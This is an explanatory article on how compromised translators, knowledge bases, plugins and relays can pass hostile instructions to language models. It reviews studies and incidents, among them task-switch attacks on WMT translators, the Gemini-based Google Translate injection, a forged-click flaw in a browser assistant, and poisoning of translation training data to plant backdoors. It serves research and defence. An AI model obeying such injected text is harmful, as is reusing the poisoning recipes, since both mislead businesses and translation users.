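# How compromised translators, knowledge bases, plugins and relays pass hostile instructions to language models

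## How text from other systems reaches a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Companies build LLMs into customer service desks, coding tools, search engines and office assistants. In most of these products, other software fetches, converts and selects the text the model receives. For example, a translation service turns a foreign letter into English, a search component picks passages from a store of documents, and a plugin reports the state of an order. An intermediary is any component that carries, converts or selects text between its source and the model, or between the model and the software around it. The security problem is that an LLM receives both instructions and information as text, so someone who can influence what an intermediary delivers may be able to give the model instructions.

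### The context and the agent loop

A model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, documents, and the results of earlier actions. Software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds them to the model as one sequence.

An agent is software in which an LLM repeatedly chooses actions and reads their results. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model reads the context and emits a tool call, a structured output that names an operation and its parameters, such as "send email" with an address and a text. The agent software executes the call and appends the result to the context. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. The order of the actions depends on the context, including retrieved documents and tool results from outside, and no programmer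 fixes it in advance.

Text also accumulates in the model's context. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and that the prompt grows with the conversation. A hostile sentence in the third tool result is still in the prompt when the model chooses its fortieth action, unless the software has removed it.

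### A shop's support agent

For example, an online shop's support agent receives a message in Turkish. The agent software uses an outside service to translate it into English, then searches the shop's knowledge base, a store of documents, and adds the best-matching passages to the context. It also has an order plugin, a third-party component with tools for looking up orders and paying refunds. Many plugins connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which servers offer tools and data to AI applications. The agent software reaches its model through a relay, a service that forwards requests to the model provider and returns the responses. In this example, the attacker wants a refund for a parcel that arrived with nothing wrong.

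| Party | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The agent's replies | The Turkish message |
| Translation service | The message, and the reply if it translates that too | The English text the model reads; the Turkish text the customer reads |
| Knowledge base | The search query, which often repeats words from the message | Which passages enter the context, and their wording |
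| Order plugin | The details of each call: order number, amount, account | The description of its tools; the order record it returns; what happens to the money |
| Relay | The whole context and every output of the model | All of it, including tool calls on their way back to the agent software |

An attacker who controls the translation service still has to get the model to act, but one who controls the relay can change the model's requests directly. For example, when the model sends a request to look up an order, the relay can replace it with a request for a refund, which the agent software then pays. A better model would not prevent this, because the model made no mistake.

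### Why an LLM has no hard boundary between instructions and data

Databases once had a problem that looks similar. A web form asks for a name, a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C warns developers not to expect the same cure for LLMs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An LLM does not separate commands from data, because it processes both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

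Developers use special tags to separate the parts of the sequence: the system's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning and the results of tools. They also train models to use tool results as information and never to obey instructions in them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary".

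Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from a model's internal activations. Because only the tags varied, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. The researchers then put text written in the style of a user inside tool tags. The style outweighed the tag, and the classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88% across four open models.

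The same measurement predicts whether attacks succeed. In 1,000 trials, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page that contained a planted command to upload a secret file. They kept the command the same but varied the words around it, sometimes stating that the text came from the user. The attack worked 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. The classifier needs access to a model's activations, so these results cover only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, not the larger closed ones.

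There is also a theorem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of representation differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At TV = 0.9 the best possible guess is still wrong one time in twenty. The error vanishes only when there is no overlap, and at the model's input there always is some, because the word "refund" gets the same vector whether the shop or the attacker wrote it.

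Training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same content in endless ways. From this, Pant and colleagues prove that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that decisions like calling a tool depend only on what untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded. The proof is weakest for the deeper layers, where the surrounding text has already altered each word's vector. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there rather than derive it, though measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption look reasonable. The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not give the rate at which attacks succeed. It also does not apply to systems where the decision is made outside the model, such as by a separate program that determines whether a refund is allowed.

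### Indirect prompt injection

Security researchers call it direct prompt injection when a user types a hostile instruction into a chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it processes, as if the user or developer had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

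*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe the attack in full. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in web pages, emails and code comments, and tested them on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot and mock applications of their own. In one session, Bing Chat persuaded a user posing as a journalist to give a name, then offered a link with that name hidden in it. In a mock email client, the model forwarded the planted instructions to everyone in the address book. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it accepted similar prompts from a web page.

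These demonstrations were meant to show that such attacks were possible, and they did not include success rates. In one of them, instructions in the comments of a code package were much less effective on Copilot when the package was part of a larger program.

In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first on its list of LLM risks for the third year running. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the number of recorded incidents is fairly low.

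### Where the attacker can stand

An attacker's easiest option is to put instructions in the source text and let an uncompromised intermediary pass them on. For example, a customer writing in Turkish can add a sentence telling whatever model reads the message to approve a refund. A competent translation service will translate that sentence accurately into English. The customer doesn't have to break into any system, and a better translator would, if anything, make the attack more reliable.

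An attacker can also corrupt the data an intermediary depends on. Suppose the shop's knowledge base indexes a public help forum, and the attacker posts a made-up policy there that grants a refund without a return for any late parcel. The search component, working as designed, retrieves the post. The post doesn't need to contain an instruction, because even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still act on a false statement of fact. Translation systems similarly depend on the text they learned from.

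Finally, the attacker may control the intermediary outright, having bought the plugin from its developer, stolen the relay operator's password, or set up the relay themselves. This takes more effort or money but allows more precise attacks. The attacker can forward everything unchanged for months, then alter one response to one customer.

OWASP's categories follow roughly these lines. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt injection, the poisoning of data and models, and supply-chain weaknesses such as compromised plugins as separate entries. *SOK*, a systematisation of attacks on running agents, sorts them by whether they arrive through data or through tools. The data may pass through the context once or persist in memory, while attacks through tools can occur when an agent discovers a tool, when someone implements it or when the agent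 invokes it. The attacker's position is a more useful guide for choosing a defence. A customer can still write a hostile sentence after the translation company's identity has been verified, and screening customers' messages does not protect against a dishonest relay.

### The confused deputy

The agent has permission to pay a refund, but none of these attackers does, except one who controls the order plugin. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program has authority and a party without it gets the program to misuse it.

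The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The company's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a user asked the compiler for debugging output and named the billing file as the place to put it, the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company but could not specify which authority to use for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it, so that users can pass on only the rights they hold.

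*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the definition to agents. The agent has permission to use a resource, the user who started the task doesn't, and the agent uses it on the user's behalf anyway. For example, an employee asks for everybody's salary and gets the list because the agent can open the personnel database.

An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler. Tymshare's compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names, whereas the support agent has to work out from prose who is asking for what, and some of that prose comes from people who are not its users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps two maps, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. The order plugin appears on both because the agent needs permission to use it but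 should not follow instructions in what it returns. David C is more pessimistic, arguing that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so a designer should assume the confusion will happen and limit the damage. Hardy's kind of repair is still possible outside the model. For example, a payment system can check for itself whether the customer is owed a refund and refuse the request if not, whether the agent is confused or dishonest.

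An attacker can also trigger a model's actions without writing any text for it to read. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported a finding by the firm Manifold Security about Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was genuine. Another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

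### How a good name hides the origin of a text

Even if the shop hired the most reputable translation company it could find, the customer would still be the author of the English text. The text arrives under the company's name, and the company's servers prove their identity on every connection, but this only establishes who delivered it.

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give a rule for tracking trust. The label "trusted tool" covers only the channel, so when such a tool reads outside data, its output deserves no more trust than the least trusted thing it read. Many systems lose the information they would need to apply this rule. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) lists translation, summary and paraphrase among the operations that can preserve a text's meaning while dropping its security labels.

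Text can seem more credible after passing through another system. According to *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), passing a claim through a tool strengthens it only if the tool contributes a new observation or a validated rule of inference. The order plugin contributes an observation when it looks up a delivery date, but the translation service contributes none when it translates the customer's claim that the parcel never came. The translated claim still appears in the context as the output of a respected company's software.

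In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) measured how easily a claim's origin is lost between one step and the next. They wrote 100 sets of web pages about invented subjects. In each set, several pages repeat a claim that comes from a single weak origin, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged 97 of the 100 correctly when asked about the origin directly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3.

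Newer models are far more careful when they can read the pages themselves. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 presented none of the 100 claims as established, while GPT-4o presented 72 that way. The test concerns doubtful facts and contains no hostile instructions, so these numbers do not apply to the refund case. The same mechanism probably does apply, because even a careful model cannot consider where a text came from if an earlier step left that information out.

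### The odds along a chain

The shop depends on four intermediaries. Add a fifth, say a service that reads the text in photographed receipts, and suppose that each has a 2% chance of compromise in a given year, independently of the others. The 2% is an illustration and no one's measurement. Each intermediary then stays sound with probability 0.98, all five stay sound with probability 0.98^5, and the chance that at least one is compromised is

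1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

or about 9.6%. With twenty intermediaries it would be 33%.

Assuming that intermediaries fail independently is convenient but unrealistic, because software suppliers rent from the same cloud companies and build on the same open-source libraries, and one stolen password sometimes gives access to several systems. If all five intermediaries were always compromised together, the chance of at least one compromise would drop to 2%, but the attacker would then control all five. Suppose the shop guards against fraud by comparing the plugin's records with the relay's logs. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are compromised in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If they fail together, the chance is 2%, fifty times as high, and the comparison is worthless whenever either one is compromised.

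The 9.6% figure also isn't the chance of a fraudulent refund. A passage planted in the knowledge base has to match the search and then influence the model, whereas a hostile relay can write the refund call itself. The figure also excludes attacks by a customer who adds a sentence to a Turkish message, because these work even when all five intermediaries are working correctly.

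## Source text that takes control of a translator

Older translation systems learned from paired sentences and were built only to translate. Many services now use an LLM, which receives a prompt asking for a translation, followed by the text. If a customer hides an instruction in a Turkish message, the LLM translating it can treat it as a command to follow, as the agent's model can.

### Relaying an instruction and obeying it

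The translator may correctly translate a hidden request for a refund into English along with the customer's complaint. The attack then works only if the agent's model follows the request.

The translator may instead obey the customer's instruction. The customer would write it for the translator, for example telling it to replace the complaint with a note that a manager has already approved the refund. The agent's model then receives fluent English that contains a false statement and no instruction.

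A customer could have written that false statement in Turkish and let the service translate it. But when the translator obeys an instruction in the customer's text, the statement can look like a translator's note. It then seems to come from the translation company, and an agent may give it more weight than a customer's own claim. The attacker gains more when the reader relies on the translation of a document, such as a contract or a medical record, and can't read the original.

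A shop also needs two checks, because one that catches a relayed instruction may miss an obeyed one, and vice versa. When a translator relays an instruction, the English matches the Turkish, so comparing them reveals nothing, but a filter can look for the instruction in the English. When the translator obeys the instruction, the English may look harmless to a filter, but comparing it with the Turkish would reveal a missing or added sentence. The comparison would also help against a translation model that someone has trained to mistranslate, but in the attacks described here the model is sound and only the text misleads it.

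### Questions that models answered instead of translating

*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) tested whether models told to translate a question would obey an inserted instruction to answer it instead. The researchers started from TruthfulQA, an existing set of 817 English questions written to test whether models answer truthfully. They translated the questions into German, French, Romanian and Russian with a dedicated translation model, which wasn't trained to follow instructions and so had no tendency to answer them, and removed the bad translations by hand. The attack added a short sentence before each question, in the same language, telling the model to answer the question rather than translate it. Questions suit this test because a translated question is still a question, while an answer usually isn't.

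BLEU, the usual score for translations, did not distinguish translating a question from answering it. It measures how many words and word sequences a translation shares with a reference. In one example, the reference was a question about which movies are still banned in Australia for being offensive. A good translation that used "films" and "offensiveness" scored 23. A failed one, which answered that no movies are banned in Australia for being offensive, scored 39 because it repeated the end of the question word for word.

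Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended with a question mark and called this share accuracy. These are averages over all the models they tested in each direction:

| Direction | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.904 | 0.629 |
| English to German | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| French to English | 0.926 | 0.734 |
| English to French | 0.739 | 0.545 |

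Accuracy was lowest when the source text was in English. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question distracts a model more in the language it knows best, since English dominates the training data. But the attack itself lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both directions: 27 points from German to English and 24 from English to German, and 19 points each way between English and French. Most of the gap existed without the attack, because the models already failed to translate many plain English questions. Two of the six model families, T5 and FLAN-T5, could also translate only from English, so they affect only the averages for English source text.

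Checking for a question mark is a crude measure that can overcount both successes and failures. Without an example translation in the prompt, Llama 2 often repeated the English question instead of translating it, which counted as a success. Some T5 models produced blank output, which counted as a failure although they had followed no instructions.

The study mainly tested whether larger models resist better, and the results were mixed. In translation from English into German and French, OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models did best at the middle sizes and much worse at the largest, 175 billion parameters. Two later OpenAI models of the same size reversed the decline. Llama 2 also got worse with size when the prompt held only the task, but adding a single example translation removed most of the effect. Its chat version got worse and then better again as size increased. T5 and FLAN-T5 showed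 no clear trend. These models are now several generations old, so the study is useful mainly for its method.

### The WMT 2024 test suite

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which research groups and companies translate the same texts. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) submitted the trivia questions to the 2024 competition in all its language pairs, with five attack formats.

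The first format was the older, direct attack, a sentence telling the system to answer and not to translate. The second, a task switch, gave a sentence and its finished translation before asking a question, so that the developer's request to translate would seem to apply to the part already done. The third added a worked example of a question and its answer to the task switch. The last two repeated both task switches in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, in case the translation system also put its input in JSON and mistook the attacker's fields for its own.

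The reference translations included the attacker's instruction, so translating it faithfully counted as correct. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives the percentage of answers first, then the percentage of translations.

| Attack | General-purpose LLMs | LLMs tuned for translation | Other submissions | Commercial online systems |
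|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 92 | 6 / 93 | 6 / 62 | 7 / 91 |
| Direct | 46 / 48 | 26 / 65 | 22 / 40 | 14 / 76 |
| Task switch | 39 / 44 | 31 / 52 | 30 / 18 | 32 / 49 |
| Task switch with example | 36 / 36 | 27 / 52 | 23 / 17 | 28 / 51 |
| Task switch in JSON | 13 / 67 | 10 / 76 | 13 / 25 | 6 / 78 |
| Task switch in JSON with example | 22 / 47 | 10 / 76 | 14 / 23 | 6 / 77 |

General-purpose LLMs, a group that included GPT-4 and Claude 3, answered the question in 46% of direct attacks. LLMs that their makers had tuned for translation did so in 26%, and the four commercial online systems in 14%. Training a model for one job seems to make it harder to divert. But GPT-4o mini classed 6 or 7% of outputs as answers even without an attack, so a few percentage points of every figure may come from its classification mistakes or from systems that answer unprompted.

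Miceli-Barone and Sun call the online systems strikingly robust, but the direct attack results support this better than the rest of the table does. Under the plain task switch, the online systems answered 32% of the time, about as often as the tuned LLMs. Miceli-Barone and Sun also write that the JSON attacks confused systems, which then produced neither translations nor answers. GPT-4o mini's verdicts suggest a milder effect. Averaged over all systems, 26% of outputs were neither translations nor answers under the plain task switch and 27% under its JSON version, while the share of translations rose from 41% to 62%.

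For the shop, the second number in each cell matters as much as the first. Under the direct attack, commercial systems delivered a translation 76% of the time, compared with 48% for general-purpose LLMs, and a correct translation includes the instruction. The systems that better resist the instruction are therefore also more likely to pass it on. If the agent's model follows a translated instruction with probability *q*, the relay succeeds with probability of about 0.76*q* through a commercial system and 0.48*q* through a general-purpose LLM. Switching to a more robust translator lowers the risk of a distorted message but raises the risk that the agent receives a well-formed instruction.

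Systems that translated untouched text well also tended to resist the attacks better, but the link was weak. Each additional ten BLEU points went with a drop of 1.6 percentage points in the average attack success rate, and translation quality accounted for about 14% of the variation in that rate between systems. A shop can't infer from a good translation score that the service is safe.

### Why a warning in the prompt helps translators less

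A developer can respond by writing a stronger prompt. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested this defence in August 2026 on six open models, which had to translate, summarise, answer questions about a passage, and classify a text as positive or negative. They planted commands to output a fixed phrase and nothing else, and counted an attack as successful when the model obeyed. They used six levels of prompt, each adding one protection to the previous level. The results for Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, are given as the number of successful attacks out of 500.

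| Protection added to the prompt | Translation | Summary | Questions on a passage | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 443 | 499 | 262 | 458 |
| Task moved to the system's instructions | 462 | 498 | 241 | 481 |
| Tags around the text | 359 | 490 | 80 | 343 |
| A cue such as "Translation:" at the end | 294 | 367 | 143 | 379 |
| Task repeated after the text | 187 | 134 | 50 | 25 |
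| Warning to ignore instructions in the text | 190 | 31 | 18 | 1 |

With the bare prompt, translation was no more vulnerable than summarising. As protections were added, the other tasks became fairly safe, but translation stopped improving at 190 successful attacks out of 500, or 38%. The final warning, which told the model to treat the source as literal text, cut successful attacks on summarising from 134 to 31 but made no difference to translation. Moving the task into the system's instructions, a step many developers take for granted, slightly increased the number of successful attacks on translation.

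Across all six models, translation was also the least robust of the four tasks. Qin and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' attention patterns to predict whether an attack would succeed, and defined a robustness score as

1 − (average predicted probability of success)

so that 1 means that every attack should fail. Translation scored 0.265 with the bare prompt and 0.487 with the strongest, against 0.622 and 0.831 for questions on a passage. Qin and colleagues propose that a request to answer from a passage reminds the model that the passage is only material, whereas a model that must transform every sentence is more likely to pass on or act on an instruction among them.

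The scoring may exaggerate the problem somewhat. About a fifth of the planted phrases are codes or system messages that a faithful translation might leave unchanged, and a loose scoring rule would count some of those translations as obedience. This is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 190 against 1.

The test also helps explain the earlier results on size. Averaged over the four tasks, the score with the bare prompt fell from 0.420 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.206 for the largest, but with the strongest prompt it rose from 0.516 to 0.837. Larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's, so they benefit more from a prompt that makes clear whose instructions to follow. Sun and Miceli-Barone had seen a similar effect when one example translation removed most of Llama 2's decline.

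Qin and colleagues used their classifier to build a defence, BASIS, which rejects a text only if the model is about to obey an instruction in it. Rejecting every text that contains an instruction would stop a translator from handling much ordinary writing, such as user manuals. The selective approach makes sense for a translator that works alone. In a chain, however, BASIS also lets through instructions that the translator will translate faithfully and pass to the agent, a risk that the test did not measure. With Qwen3-32B and the strongest prompt, BASIS passed about six in ten of the attacks that the translator would have resisted. It also missed some attacks that the translator obeyed, and these made up 10% of all attacks.

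### Google Translate in February 2026

According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google moved its translation service to its Gemini models in December 2025. Some weeks later, a Tumblr user called Argumate typed a question in Chinese and, on the next line, an English request to answer the question in parentheses as part of the translation. Google Translate translated the question into English and then answered it.

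A user of the forum LessWrong repeated the tests on 7 February 2026 and published the results as *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026). All of Argumate's examples worked except one asking for an opinion of Google's founders, which the service refused. When asked whether it was conscious, the service answered about half of the time. It also answered questions about arithmetic and the capital of France, and the method worked with different kinds of brackets. Asked what it was, the service described itself as a large language model trained by Google.

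The attack had narrow limits. It worked from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. Google Translate simply translated the request when it was in French, German or Japanese. The request also needed a line of its own, and rewording it broke the attack. The LessWrong user had no firm explanation for the last point and suggested that the phrase might resemble the instructions Google used in training. Whatever the reason, a line of English in a message that should be entirely Turkish is easy for software to notice, so a shop could have screened for this version of the attack. (Turkish was not among the languages in the published tests.)

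The WMT 2024 suite could not have revealed this behaviour because the competition's format limited Miceli-Barone and Sun to single-line texts. With Czech and Japanese source texts, they had noticed that commercial systems were most affected when the attack was in English.

Other people who tried to reproduce the result had mixed success. One commenter on the LessWrong post succeeded only with automatic language detection switched on. Another got an answer in desktop Firefox, but when the browser identified itself as a phone, the translator returned the English request without answering it. By 10 February, at least one person could not reproduce the result with or without automatic detection. A commenter who collected reports from LessWrong and Tumblr estimated that it worked for about half of desktop users and no phone users.

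One likely explanation is that Google was running more than one translator. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on 9 February that only the new "Advanced" mode answered questions and that switching to "Classic" mode avoided the problem. This would explain the failures on phones if Google served them the older system, though nobody outside Google has confirmed which users received which model.

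Google had made no public comment by 9 February. The LessWrong user decided not to report the behaviour to the company's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, because the programme excluded prompt injections. It is unclear whether the behaviour persists. The failed attempts of 10 February could mean that Google had fixed it, or that those users had been using the older translator all along.

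The Decoder reports that someone known as Pliny the Liberator also used this technique to get instructions for making drugs and malware. That is a user's attack on the service's content rules, and it doesn't harm people who rely on translations. The LessWrong user did not test the routes that matter for applications that use translations: documents, whole websites and the API, which other companies' software uses to send text to Google. An instruction in a web page could alter the translation for every visitor who reads the page in another language. The shop's agent would use the API, and the February results don't show whether the model behind it also answered questions.

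### Translators trained to follow instructions

Translation customers increasingly want more than a plain rendering, such as a formal tone, the company's own product names, or a file that keeps its layout. WMT made such requests part of its 2026 competition. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the texts would come with instructions on how to translate them, but that systems could ignore them. In a later message to entrants, *Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites* (2026), Kocmi explained that the human annotators would see the same instructions and that following them would improve a system's score.

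These instructions come from the developer or the customer of the translation service. A model trained to follow them may also follow similar sentences in the source text. The 2024 attacks used instructions to stop translating, which plainly contradicted the system's task. The Google Translate attack left the task in place and added a request for something extra in the translation. Such a request is much closer to a legitimate note about tone or format, and may differ from one only in its position in the text.

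Entrants trained their models to follow instructions in different ways. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on ordinary translations mixed with examples that carry requirements on voice, terminology, style and structure. They then trained it to imitate the responses of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to such requirements. Qin and colleagues had found that a model of that name, given a bare prompt, obeyed 443 of 500 commands hidden in texts for translation. Nobody knows whether the smaller model also learned to obey hidden commands. Heavy training on translation may have countered this tendency, as it seems to have done for the tuned LLMs in 2024.

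Wang and colleagues list seven kinds of training example with instructions, from game dialogue to medical text. None of the definitions mentions source text containing instructions that the model should translate rather than follow. Adding such examples would be the obvious way to teach the difference and would take little extra work, because the team already uses an LLM to write most of its instruction data.

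Some of Lumen's other steps may help by accident. The software splits web pages and JSON files into pieces, gives the model only the text, and then reassembles them, so the model can't confuse an attacker's field names with the system's. It also flags outputs of unusual length or in the wrong script, which might catch a translator that returned one word for a long complaint but would miss a false statement of about the right length.

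*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two general-purpose LLMs, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, without training either one. The competition's instructions go in the system prompt and the source text in the user's message. Each model translates a text eight times, trying to improve on its previous version, and Gemini then compares the candidates in pairs to choose the winner. The source text appears in all of these prompts, so an instruction hidden in it has many chances to work and could target the comparison as well as the translation. The design could also protect the result, because if only some of the attempts obey the instruction, a comparison that favours accuracy should discard them. Wu and colleagues report no injection test, so it isn't known which effect is stronger.

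The experiments in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) separate instructions from source text even less. They put the user's instruction about tone and the text to translate in the same message, one after the other, each with a plain label in front. A customer who knows the format could include the instruction label in the text. The model, which is instructed to follow the user's instructions, would then receive two that look alike.

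These projects' published scores do not measure this weakness. Lumen earned 4.49 out of 5 for following instructions, level with GPT-5.5, but those instructions were the competition's own. A system could earn full marks on that scale and still obey every instruction a stranger puts in the source text. Small changes to the 2024 suite would be enough to test for this. The hidden requests would read like notes on style and spread over several lines, and the scoring would count separately how often a system relays them and how often it obeys them. WMT (2026) made such a test easier by letting contributors to its test-suite track specify the prompt that goes with their texts.

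## Translation systems made to mistranslate

While a hostile sentence in a customer's message affects only the translation of that message, an attacker who alters the translator can make it mistranslate other people's innocent messages. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor, and they call the word or phrase that sets it off a trigger. An attacker can create a backdoor through data poisoning, which means planting material in a system's training data so that the system later behaves as the attacker wants. Someone with access to the running service can also change its output without retraining it.

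The main experiments on poisoned translators date from 2020 to 2024 and used systems built only to translate. They show that an attacker may need very little text to poison one.

### False sentence pairs

These older systems learn from paired sentences, or parallel text. Developers collect much of it with software that looks for sentences that seem to match on websites that publish the same page in two languages. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, examined what happens when an attacker publishes false pairs for this software to find. They took genuine German-English pairs about helping refugees, left the German alone and changed "help" to "stop" in the English. A system trained on the result translated a German statement that the EU was helping refugees as a statement that it was trying to stop them.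 It still translated each part of the phrase correctly when it appeared separately.

The false pairs first have to get past the software that collects training data. Xu and colleagues downloaded 48 pairs of news pages from the UN refugee agency's website, added false pairs to their own copies and ran Bitextor, a standard extraction tool, with a strict filter meant to remove bad translations. Bitextor accepted 35% of the false pairs, which were good translations with one wrong word. That was only slightly lower than the 42% it accepted of genuine pairs added in the same way.

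In a small training set of 196,900 pairs, 32 false pairs (0.016%) were enough for the attack to succeed at least 65% of the time. But the researchers had made the attack easier by removing every genuine pair that contained the trigger. With just 16 correct examples of the word "immigrant" in the data, the attacker needed about twice as many false pairs to reach 80% success.

Xu and colleagues then used 29.6 million sentence pairs to retrain the system that had won the German-English competition at WMT in 2019. They tried to make it translate "immigrant" as "illegal immigrant", despite 6,356 genuine pairs that contained the word.

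| False pairs planted | Share of the training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0017% | 0.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% |

The paper's introduction mentions a budget of 0.1%, which would be almost 30,000 pairs, but the researchers never planted more than 8,192. Percentages are a poor guide to the risk because an attacker mainly has to outweigh the correct translations of the trigger, which makes rare names and phrases the easiest targets. The poisoned systems scored between 40.4 and 40.8 BLEU and the clean one scored 40.7, so ordinary quality tests would not reveal the attack.

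Developers often train an existing system further on their own text, which is known as fine-tuning. When Xu and colleagues poisoned a system and then fine-tuned it on clean data, the attack's average success rate fell to 3% at most and usually to almost zero. Fine-tuning could therefore protect a company that buys a translation model and adapts it, but the test favoured the defender. The clean data was nearly twice the size of the poisoned data, and the researchers had added correct examples of the trigger to it. They warn that the backdoor may survive if there are too few such examples.

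The last batch of training data has the most influence, which also helps an attacker who supplies it. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished 2019 system on data with 32 false pairs, the attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time, even though the system had first learned from tens of millions of clean pairs.

### Back-translation

Parallel text is scarce, so developers make more of it by back-translation. To train a system that translates German into English, they take ordinary English sentences, have another system translate them into German, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. An attacker who wants to tamper with that data then needs to publish only English text.

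Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, tried to make a German-English system insult Albert Einstein. Publishing sentences about "dopey Albert Einstein" did not work well on a large system. Back-translating these sentences into German usually produces a German word for "dopey", so a system trained on the result learns to write "dopey" only when the German contains that word.

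The researchers therefore exploited a common fault in translation systems, which sometimes drop words. They gave two commercial services an English sentence with the word "reprobate" placed between "Nobel Prize" and "Albert Einstein", and asked for German, French and Chinese. Only one of the six translations contained any trace of "reprobate". When back-translation drops the insult, it pairs a polite German sentence with an insulting English one, and the new system learns to add the insult itself.

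An attacker can find suitable sentences by running candidates through a translation service and keeping those whose translations omit the planted word. For the phrase "flat earth", only about 2% of candidates passed. Wang and colleagues got more by having a language model complete the openings of passing sentences in new ways.

Their larger test used 5 million sentence pairs and 5 million English sentences for back-translation. The attacker planted 1,024 sentences, or 0.02% of the English text. Unselected sentences produced the insult only 0.7% of the time. Selected sentences were far more effective, and as few as 256 had a noticeable effect. As a defence, the researchers repeated the genuine pairs eight times in the training data, but the attack still succeeded 43% of the time. The attacker doesn't need the developer's back-translation system, because sentences selected with Google Translate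 worked almost as well.

### From one language pair to another

A multilingual translator uses one model for many languages, which share its vocabulary and parameters. This helps languages with little training text, but it also lets an attacker corrupt translations from one language by poisoning data in another that few people check. *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by poisoning Malay-Javanese data and looking for the planted words in translations from Indonesian into English. The poisoned data made up 1,024 of 98.78 million sentence pairs, or about one in 96,000. Depending on the method, 13 to 20% of the Indonesian test sentences were translated with the planted word.

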